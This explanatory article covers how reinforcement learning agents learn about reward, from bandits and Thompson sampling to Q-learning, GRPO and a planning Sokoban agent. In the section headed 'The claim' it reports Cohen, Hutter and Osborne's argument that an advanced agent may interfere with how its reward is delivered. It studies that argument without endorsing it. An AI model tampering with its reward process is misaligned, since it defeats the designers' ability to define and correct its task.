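# How reinforcement learning agents learn what produces reward, and why more capable agents are expected to know it more accurately

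## Actions, rewards and what an agent can know about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Sutton and Barto (2018) identify two distinguishing features in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The learner has to discover by trial which actions produce reward, and an action may affect rewards that arrive much later. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct answer, whereas a reinforcement learner receives only a score for what it did, not the action it should have taken. The pathologist William Thompson posed a version of this problem in 1933, before it was called reinforcement learning, about two untested medical treatments. Engineers now use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and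 the language models behind chatbots.

Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI depend a good deal on how much a reinforcement learning agent has to know about the link between its actions and its rewards, and on whether a more capable agent has to know more.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

The agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The observation can be anything from a camera image to a line of text, but the reward is a single number. Designers choose the reward to represent what they want done. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every step until it is out, so that a faster exit gives a higher total reward. The reward process is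 the whole chain of events that turns behaviour into that number. It may involve a line of code, a sensor on a vat of bacteria or a person at a keyboard.

The most general kind of agent remembers everything. After t steps its history is

h = (a₁, o₁, r₁, a₂, o₂, r₂, …, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ),

where a stands for an action, o for an observation and r for a reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it acts: for every possible history, it gives the probability of each action the agent could take next. The environment has probabilities of its own, for the next observation and reward given the history and the latest action, and the agent usually starts out ignorant of them.

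Agents need memory because a single observation can be ambiguous. Murphy's (2024) survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places that each call for a different action. An agent that remembers the turns it took can often tell these places apart. But histories grow without limit and long ones rarely repeat, so an agent that treated each history as a new situation could never reuse what it had learned. Practical agents therefore compress the history into an internal state, which they update at every step.

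### Markov decision processes

Much of the theory assumes that the boiling down has already succeeded. The result is a Markov decision process, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, defines by five ingredients:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the number that goes with that transition;
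- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state more than on the world. The state has to include everything about the past that still affects the future. If it does, the agent can ignore the history and use a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s.

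One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns 1 point. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it uses power. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low with probability β. Otherwise the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The five combinations of state and action and a handful of numbers specify the entire problem.

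Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the hardware that does it is inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. (Murphy is less strict, and in one diagram has the agent compute its own rewards by comparing its state with a goal.) Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, and they note that an agent often knows quite a bit about how its rewards are produced.

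### Return, value and the Bellman equation

An agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would do badly at many tasks. The can-collecting robot would never recharge. What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an agent takes three actions, receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. The return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Working backwards gives the same answer. Just before the last action, the return is 1. One step earlier it is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and one step before that it is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At each point, the return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after it. Many learning algorithms use this relationship.

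With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is called "myopic". As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

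Since both the environment and the policy can involve chance, the agent can only aim at the expected return, and this is what "value" means. The value of a state, v(s), is the return to expect from that state under a given policy. The value of an action, q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking that action in that state and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can come after it. In words, the value of a state is the average, over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In symbols:

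v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ( R(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) )

Sutton and Barto illustrate the equation with a grid of 25 squares on which an agent moves north, south, east or west with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. The centre square has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Moves between these squares give no reward, so the right-hand side of the equation is 0.9 × (2.3 + 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.675, which rounds to the centre square's value of 0.7. Good choices depend on value, which can differ a good deal from reward. Another square on the grid gives the agent 10 points whenever it leaves, but has a value of only 8.8, because leaving takes the agent to a spot near the edge, where a random walker keeps bumping into the wall and losing a point each time.

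The equation for the best possible policy is the same except that it takes the maximum over actions instead of the average. An agent with the correct action values for that policy would need nothing else to act perfectly, because it could choose the action with the highest value in its current state.

### Learning when the rules are unknown

If P and R are known, a computer can calculate the best policy by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Chess and Go programs such as AlphaZero come close to this, since their programmers give them the rules. For that reason, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen suggests in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that "optimal control" might be a better name for what they do. In reinforcement learning proper, the agent has to learn the effects of its actions as it acts.

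The agent has to divide its time between exploitation, taking the action that looks best so far, and exploration, trying others in case they turn out better. A simple method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability, say 0.1. With two actions, the agent then picks the worse-looking one 5% of the time, whether its estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9, which is wasteful in the first case. Under Boltzmann exploration, the probability of choosing an action increases with its estimated reward. In Murphy's comparison, an agent using this method tries the worse-looking action 45% of the time when the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9, and practically never when they are 9 and 1. How much an agent explores limits what it can learn about reward from its own experience, because an action it has never tried has produced no data.

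Agents also differ in what they learn from the data. A model-free agent learns values, or a policy, directly. The can-collecting robot, for example, could learn five numbers, one for each combination of state and action, and adjust them as rewards come in. These numbers don't separately record how likely the battery is to die and how large the penalty for a rescue is; both are combined in the value of searching on a low battery. Some model-free methods don't learn values either, and instead adjust the policy so that actions with high returns become more probable.

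A model-based agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions. The robot would estimate α, β, the average reward from searching and from waiting, and the penalty for a rescue, then use these estimates to decide what to do. Together they form a world model, a term that covers anything that predicts what follows an action, whether programmers built it as a separate part or it developed inside a network. Murphy gives the usual argument for learning a model: model-free methods may need a very large number of interactions to find a good policy, and interactions with the real world are expensive. Model-free and model-based methods overlap, and Sutton and Barto describe a spectrum from trial and error to deliberate planning.

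### Language models as agents

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text and then, in most current systems, train it further by reinforcement learning. The reward comes from a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the output. The grader can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run a set of tests on code. Essays and summaries have no such check, so developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer and use its score, or ask another language model to judge.

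Murphy describes two ways to fit this into the framework. In the first, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the episode ends there. In the second, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Transitions are trivial because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. The reward is 0 for every token except the last, whose reward is the score for the whole answer. Either way, thousands of tokens of reasoning may receive only a single score.

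The algorithm GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, turns these scores into changes in the network without estimating values. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often about eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answers get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in an answer is assigned that answer's figure, and training makes tokens with positive figures more probable and those with negative figures less probable.

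Murphy also describes a multi-turn example in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has four turns to guess a number between 1 and 10. A correct guess earns a reward of 1, and a reply from which the game cannot extract a number receives a penalty of 0.1. If the model runs out of turns, it earns less the further off its last guess was. Over 20 rounds of training, the average reward rose from 0.8 to 1.0 and the replies shrank from about 900 tokens to about 500. The number of turns stayed at around three because the model was already halving the range with each guess before training began.

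### Two meanings of "agent"

The text that goes into Murphy's model contains the rules of the game, the earlier guesses and the hints of "higher" or "lower", but not the reward. The code puts the reward in a separate record, which the training program used to calculate the changes to the network's weights that improved the model's behaviour.

This is possible because "agent" can refer to either of two things. One is the learning algorithm, which receives the reward and revises the policy. The other is the trained policy, which turns observations into actions. In Murphy's general notation, with θ for the policy's adjustable parameters, z for its internal state and A for the algorithm, the two look like this:

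new θ = A(old θ, a, z, r)

next action = π(z; θ)

The reward r appears only in the first line. The algorithm therefore receives reward, but the policy may not. The agent with the full history, described at the start, combines the two roles because its policy takes past rewards as input and can adjust to them as it acts. Many language models work differently. Cohen pointed out in the interview that ChatGPT's users could not enter rewards as they went along, and that the developers must have supplied them in training.

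What a system has learned about reward could be in the weights of its policy, in estimates that the algorithm keeps for its own use, or in both. These estimates might come from a value network, which developers may leave out when they release the policy.

### Three senses of knowledge of reward

"The agent knows how its actions lead to reward" can refer to at least three kinds of knowledge, and a system can have one without the others.

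In the weakest sense, the agent knows which actions score better. The can-collecting robot has this knowledge if its policy is to recharge when recharging is best and search when searching is best, even if nothing inside it amounts to an estimate of reward. We can measure the accuracy of this knowledge by comparing the agent's choices with the best ones available.

Predicting how much reward follows an action, either immediately or over the long run, is harder than ranking actions. Accuracy here means how close the forecast is to the outcome, and an agent can rank actions well without it. For example, adding the same constant c to every reward in a task that never ends raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The best policy doesn't change, but forecasts that were accurate before are now wrong. In GRPO, adding ten points to every score in a group, or doubling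 every score, doesn't even change the values used for training. The model can therefore learn from them which answers do better than others, but not what the scores were.

Finally, an agent may know what in the world sets the reward. Suppose a sensor on the robot's bin counts the cans. The reward might depend on the cans or on the sensor's signal, and as long as the sensor has never failed, both explanations fit every reward the robot has received. Their predictions differ only for events that have not happened yet, such as a can slipping past the sensor or a stray object setting it off. An agent could therefore predict its everyday rewards perfectly and still be wrong about what sets them. Knowing what sets the reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act well. Sutton and Barto observe that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Cohen's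 research concentrates on this third kind of knowledge. The University of Oxford's summary of that research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, uses "world-model" in a special sense, to mean an answer to the question of how actions cause rewards.

### The claim

Cohen and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter stated the claim plainly in an October 2022 article for The Conversation. An agent starts out unsure how its actions affect its rewards and learns by observing the connection. It needs some idea of that connection to choose the actions that maximise reward, so better agents should have a better idea of it. The Oxford summary accordingly takes it as known that advanced agents will be very good at telling how much reward different actions produce. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) base a warning on this claim in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*.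 They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent may conclude that what counts is the sending of the reward itself, and so has an incentive to interfere with how the reward reaches it. The Conversation article does not specify which kind of knowledge is involved, but the warning requires an agent with beliefs about what in the world sets its reward.

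## Choosing between two medical treatments

Cohen and Hutter's claim is easiest to check in a problem where there is very little to know about reward, such as Thompson's 1933 problem about two untested treatments. A doctor gives each patient one of the treatments and sees whether it works before the next patient arrives. The doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible.

The choice of treatment is the action, and the reward is 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure. Treating one patient has no effect on the next, so this is a Markov decision process with a single state. The only useful things the agent could learn about reward are the cure rates of the two treatments.

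A standard medical trial gives each treatment to half the patients and compares the results at the end. By then, half of them have had the worse treatment. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, showed how to calculate from small samples the probability that one treatment is better than the other, so that doctors could start favouring the one that seemed better early. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, quotes Thompson's view that there could be "no objection to the use of data, however meagre" as a guide while more came in.

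Statisticians have called this the two-armed bandit problem since 1956, after an imaginary slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. According to the statistician Peter Whittle, working on the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Websites now use bandit methods to choose advertisements, and a growing number of clinical trials, mainly in cancer, use them too.

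### Thompson sampling

Thompson's solution is to give each treatment to the next patient with the probability that it is the better one, given the results so far. The modern version, which Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, set out step by step, represents what the agent believes about each treatment with a Beta distribution. This is a curve over all the possible cure rates from 0 to 1, and its height at a rate θ is proportional to

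θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The agent starts with α = β = 1 for both treatments, so the curve is flat and every cure rate is equally plausible. Each cure then adds 1 to that treatment's α and each failure adds 1 to its β. The estimated cure rate is the average of the distribution, α/(α + β), and the curve gets narrower as results accumulate.

Suppose treatment A has cured 8 of 10 patients and treatment B has cured 1 of 2. A's distribution is now Beta(9, 3), with an average of 9/12 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. B's is Beta(2, 2), with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. For the next patient, the agent does the following:

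1. It draws one cure rate at random from A's distribution and one from B's.
2. It gives the patient the treatment with the higher draw.
3. It observes the result and updates α or β for that treatment only.

B's draw is higher about 18% of the time, because B's curve is wide enough to overlap substantially with A's. If the patient gets B, the chance of selecting B next time rises to 27% if the patient recovers and drops to 8% if the treatment fails.

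Thompson had no computer and did the random draws with ball bearings. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) describes the equipment as the lid of a cardboard box, bent into a triangle, and balls, some of which had been dulled in copper sulphate to tell them apart. For the example above, the lid would hold 11 white balls (one more than the number of patients who have had A) and 3 black ones (one more than the number who have had B). After a shuffle, the balls line up along the long side. A gets the next patient if 3 white balls (one more than A's failures) come before 2 black ones (one more than B's failures). B gets the patient if at least two of the first four balls are black, which has a probability of 176/1,001, or 0.18 as before.

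Thompson used this box to run simulated trials of 100 patients each. In two of them, the treatments had cure rates of 0.5 and 0.75, and the worse treatment went to 10 patients in one trial and 13 in the other. An equal split would have given it to 50.

Exploring makes the next patient more likely to get the worse treatment. In the example, the chance that B is better is 0.18, so a doctor who gave A would choose the worse treatment with probability 0.18. Under Thompson's rule, that probability is 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.3. Later patients benefit from the extra information, so how much to explore depends on how many patients are still to come or, as Jacko notes, on the discount factor if there is no fixed end.

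Thompson sampling also directs exploration to actions where learning more could change the decision. Russo and colleagues give an example in which an agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with 2 successes. The second and third actions have nearly the same estimated success rate, but the second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might be better. Thompson sampling picks the first action 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time and the second practically never.

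### How much a good learner has to explore

The usual measure of performance in bandit problems is regret, the expected number of cures lost compared with giving every patient the better treatment. With cure rates of 0.75 and 0.5, regret is 0.25 times the expected number of patients who get the worse treatment.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that no good learner can make this number too small. A good learner here is one whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of patients, whatever the true cure rates are. This condition excludes agents that do well only by luck. For example, an agent that always gives A has no regret if A is better, but does very badly if B is better.

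If the worse treatment has cure rate p, the better one has cure rate q, and there are n patients, then for large n a good learner has to give the worse treatment to at least about

ln n / I(p, q)

patients, where

I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

I(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average trial of the worse treatment provides that its cure rate is p and not q. For rates of 0.5 and 0.75, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.144. With 10,000 patients, ln n is 9.21, and the formula gives 9.21/0.144, or about 64 trials of the worse treatment. The regret is about 16 cures. Each tenfold increase in the number of patients adds only 16 more trials.

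The logarithm comes from guarding against bad luck. Suppose B's true cure rate were just above 0.75, which would make it the better treatment, but B had cured only half of its first m patients. The probability of such a run is roughly e^(−m × 0.144), and an agent that gave up on B because of it would lose cures in proportion to n. To keep the expected loss small, the agent has to make this probability about as small as 1/n, which takes ln n/0.144 trials. After 64 trials, the probability is about 1 in 10,000.

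Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that Thompson's rule achieves the Lai–Robbins minimum when rewards are either 0 or 1, settling a question open since 1933. The minimum applies as n grows without limit, so an agent can do better than this minimum in a short trial. For 100 patients, the formula gives 32 patients on the worse treatment, compared with the 10 and 13 in Thompson's box. Kaufmann and colleagues also found average regret below the theoretical minimum in some of their simulations, which ran for 20,000 steps with ten actions.

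### Precise about one treatment, vague about the other

At the end of the trial with 10,000 patients, a near-optimal agent has given the better treatment to about 9,936 of them and the worse one to about 64. If a treatment with cure rate p has been given to m patients, the standard error of its estimated cure rate is √(p(1 − p)/m). The agent's estimate therefore has a standard error of about 0.004 for the better treatment and about 0.06 for the worse one.

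How accurately the agent learns the worse treatment's cure rate depends on how close the two treatments' cure rates are. The figures below use the Lai–Robbins formula for 10,000 patients, with a cure rate of 0.75 for the better treatment.

| Cure rate of the worse treatment | Patients who get it | Cures lost | Standard error of its estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,440 | 72 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 64 | 16 | 0.06 |
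| 0.10 | 10 | 6 | 0.10 |

The agent carefully measures a treatment that is nearly as good as the best one, but tries a hopeless one only about ten times. Lai and Robbins describe the required number of trials as enough to be reasonably confident that a treatment is "not a contender". After that, the agent gains nothing by finding out whether the hopeless treatment cures 5% of patients or 15%.

Compared with an agent that has seen only a few patients, an agent that performs better ranks the treatments more reliably and forecasts the results of its usual choice more accurately. But better performance doesn't always come with more accurate estimates of both treatments. The standard trial with an equal split loses 1,250 cures, while the near-optimal agent loses 16. Yet with 5,000 patients on each treatment, the trial measures the two cure rates to within 0.006 and 0.007, and the difference between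 them to within about 0.009. The near-optimal agent estimates the difference only to within 0.06, which is nearly seven times less precise.

Recent work has proved theorems about this conflict. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) studies experiments in which one person's treatment can affect other people's results, and proves that the regret and the error in the estimated difference between treatments cannot both be as small as possible. The proof compares two situations that are identical except for a small difference in the average reward of one option. To tell them apart, an agent has to spend trials on that option, which reduces the reward it collects. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) studies choices among combinations of actions and defines a frontier of methods that cannot be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other. Methods off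 the frontier can still improve on both at once, so better performance and better knowledge can go together for a poor learner and conflict only when the learner is already efficient.

The discussion so far concerns the first two senses of knowledge of reward, ranking actions and forecasting their results. Thompson's agent has no knowledge in the third sense. It knows only four counts, which contain no information about why a treatment works or even what a cure is. If a clerk recorded some failures as cures, the agent would learn the rates in the clerk's records and choose treatments based on them.

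### Why a greedy learner can stay wrong

A greedy agent gives every patient the treatment with the highest estimated cure rate and never explores on purpose. Suppose it tries two treatments once each, with true cure rates of 0.75 and 0.5, and estimates each rate as the fraction of patients cured so far. If the better treatment fails on its first patient and the worse one succeeds, the estimates are 0 and 1. The worse treatment's estimate will fall, but it can never reach 0 because the treatment has cured one patient, so the agent never tries the better treatment again. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) points out this problem. With these cure rates, it occurs with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

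Over 10,000 patients, an agent caught this way loses about 2,500 cures. The average loss across all runs, including those where the agent avoids this problem, is at least 312 cures, compared with 16 for a near-optimal agent. With a million patients, the average loss exceeds 31,000 cures, while the near-optimal agent's rises only to 24.

More experience doesn't help, because the agent gives only the worse treatment and so never tests its mistaken belief about the better one. By the end, it estimates the worse treatment's cure rate to within 0.005, but it still estimates the better treatment's rate at 0 when the true rate is 0.75. Anyone who checked only its forecasts for the patients it treated would think its knowledge of reward was excellent.

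A greedy agent that starts from flat Beta distributions can get stuck too. Russo and colleagues simulated three actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running each method ten thousand times for a thousand steps. If the worst action succeeds on its first two tries, its estimate rises to 0.75 while the other two stay at 0.5, so the agent keeps choosing it. With more tries, the estimate settles near the true rate of 0.7, which is still above 0.5. Some greedy runs never found the best action, but by the end Thompson sampling was choosing it in the vast majority of runs.

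Greedy learning works well under some strong assumptions and badly under others, according to *Bandit Social Learning*. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) investigates when it succeeds and when it fails in problems where the result of one action carries information about others. When it fails, the agent can fit a wrong model to its early results and settle on a "decoy" action, whose later results give it no reason to switch. The probability of this does not shrink to zero, however long the agent runs. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) proves a similar failure for a succession of learners, who may give up on the better option after a limited number of trials, so that their regret grows in proportion to time.

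A small amount of exploration is enough to avoid getting stuck with the worse treatment, provided that it never stops completely. In 1952 the mathematician Herbert Robbins proposed giving each treatment at prearranged times, spaced further and further apart, and using the apparently better treatment at all other times. This guarantees that the average reward approaches the best possible, but the ideal timetable depends on the unknown cure rates. Lai and Robbins instead used the results so far to decide when to try each treatment. Their rule calculates an upper limit on how good each treatment could plausibly be, and raises that limit as the total number of patients grows. A neglected treatment is tried again whenever its limit reaches the estimated cure rate of the apparently better one.

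## Q-learning, which values actions without predicting their effects

In most reinforcement learning problems, unlike in Thompson's trial, an action changes the situation the agent faces next. Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning for such problems in his 1989 PhD thesis. According to a short history of the method by Royal Holloway, it can in principle learn the best behaviour without modelling the transition probabilities or the expected rewards.

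A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every action in every state, which estimates the action's value under the best policy. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) )

The sum of the first two terms in the brackets is a new estimate of the return. It combines the reward just received with the discounted value of the action that has the highest estimated value in the next state, s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. In effect, the agent applies the Bellman equation to one observed step at a time. It uses s′ only to look up that value, so the table does not record where actions lead.

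### A corridor with three cells

Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, and in each of them the agent can wait or move right. Moving right from C takes the agent out of the corridor, pays 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else pays anything. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent starts in A and always moves right, so the values of waiting stay at 0. The values of moving right develop like this:

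| After episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, the moves from A and B give no reward and lead to cells with a value of 0, so their values don't change. The move from C gives a reward of 1, and its value rises halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from B leads to a cell whose value is now 0.5. The new estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and B's value rises halfway there, to 0.225. The reward doesn't affect A's value until the third episode.

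By then the agent already ranks moving right above waiting in every cell, which gives the best policy, but its forecasts are still inaccurate. Its forecast for A is 0.101 when the correct figure is 0.81, and it takes ten more episodes to come within 0.01 of that figure.

### When the values are sure to become correct

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the values converge to the correct ones with probability 1 under these conditions:

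- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent stores a separate value for each combination.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each combination, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth try would do.

Greedy learners in bandit problems go wrong because they violate the third condition. That condition is strong, but Watkins and Dayan remark that no method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker one. The fixed learning rate of 0.5 in the corridor violates the fourth condition, but the values still converge because nothing there is random. If leaving C gave a reward of 1 only half the time, its value would keep fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.29.

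The proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state from one step the agent has taken, and the cards are stacked with the latest on top. To take an action, the player searches down the stack for a card with the same state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and throws away that card and everything above it. On tails, the player keeps searching down the stack. If the cards run out, the player receives the starting value.

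The agent's Q-values are exactly the best possible returns in this game. For example, after two episodes in the corridor, a player in B gets heads on the latest B card with probability ½ and moves to C. Only the first episode's C card is left below, and it gives a reward of 1 with probability ½. Tails leads to the first episode's B card, which has no C card beneath it, so the player gets no reward. The expected return is ½ × 0.9 × ½ × 1 = 0.225, as in the table. As the stack grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones. The Q-values are thus the correct values for a model built from the agent's experience, even though the agent never stores that model.

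A table is impractical for a video game because almost every screen is new. DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network), first published in 2013, replaced the table with a neural network that took in the last few frames of an Atari game and produced a value for each joystick action. It stored past steps and trained on random samples of them. It also calculated its new estimates with an older copy of the network, so that they did not shift at every update. Royal Holloway credits it with playing at the level of human experts. The convergence proof doesn't extend to neural networks, and Watkins had already shown in the thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table.

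### What the finished values contain

Anyone who has the finished values and also knows the transition probabilities can work out the average reward for each action, by rearranging the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

For moving right from B, this gives a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Moving right from C ends the episode, so nothing is subtracted and the reward is 1. Before the agent has finished learning the values, the calculation gives wrong answers. After three episodes, it gives 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.875 ≈ −0.34 for moving right from B, a penalty that doesn't exist.

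Working out the rewards from the values requires the transition probabilities. B's value of 0.9 would also fit a corridor in which moving right from B gave a reward of 0.9 and ended the episode. Even when the rewards are known, the values don't always determine where actions lead. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one rewarded goal, where the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal. If two cells are equally far away, the values cannot show which of them an action leads to, although training on enough different goals can remove the ambiguity.

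A policy contains less information about the rewards than the action values do. "Always move right" is the best policy in the corridor if the reward at the exit is 1 or 100, or if it is 0 and every step has a reward of -1. If every reward is 0, it is as good as any other policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell dealt with this problem in their 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour.

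Potential-based shaping can produce unlimited such reward functions. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for the end of the episode, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. The values of all actions in a state therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

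With Φ set to 0, 1 and 2 in A, B and C, the rewards for the three moves to the right are 0.9, 0.8 and −1, the last for leaving the corridor. Waiting in C is worse than leaving, because it gives −0.2 each time, which would add up to −2 after discounting if the agent waited forever. The best policy is still to move right in every cell, so someone who knew only the policy could not tell whether the reward for exiting is 1 or −1.

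A good policy alone therefore shows that an agent knows about reward only in the weakest sense, which is knowing how to rank actions. Converged Q-values also accurately predict how much future reward each action will lead to, but neither the policy nor the Q-values represent which features of the environment determine the reward.

### When the reward moves

Letcher and colleagues note that values are hard to reuse for a new task without more data, because they are tied to a particular reward function. Suppose the corridor changes after the values have settled, so that moving right from B gives a reward of 1 and leaving C gives no reward. The agent keeps moving right and learning as before.

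| Episodes since the change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.035 | 1.425 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.176 | 1.219 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.028 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 0.908 | 1.001 | 0.000 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's forecasts get worse before they improve. B's value comes to include the new reward while still including the old one, because the agent continues to expect the old reward from C. The error then spreads to A, whose value stays above 1 from the second episode to the seventh, even though an episode can yield at most 1 in total. If a side door in A offered an immediate reward of 1 during that time, an agent that knew the door's value would still choose the corridor, which is worth only 0.9.

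An agent that had stored the reward for each step and where each step leads could replace two numbers after the first episode and calculate the new values at once. A Q-learning agent can narrow this gap by learning from remembered steps again and again. Watkins and Dayan point out that, in the limit, this gives the same result as calculating the best actions from a model estimated from those steps. After the reward changes, however, steps remembered from before the change still carry the old rewards, and learning from them again would slow the correction.

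### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A network trained with a model-free algorithm may develop a model of its environment, even though the algorithm isn't designed to build one. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that plays the game well and performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

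They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the network's internal activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

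The routes also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows became better predictions of its later moves. In one set of puzzles, the tempting first push blocks a corridor that the agent will need later. The agent solved at least half of these puzzles without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long.

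To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues altered them. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. As the agent played, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. Random patterns of similar size worked in about 30% of cases. The researchers also made the agent push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% with random patterns. In other examples, they added a wall partway through a puzzle and the agent planned a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent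 sometimes failed to find it.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used this study to test how well AI agents do research. Stephen Chung worked on both papers. Teams of agents received a trained Sokoban player and the research question, but not the results. On average, they found 8.33 of the 11 main findings. They were better at finding the player's plans than at altering them, and they missed that the player searches from both ends.

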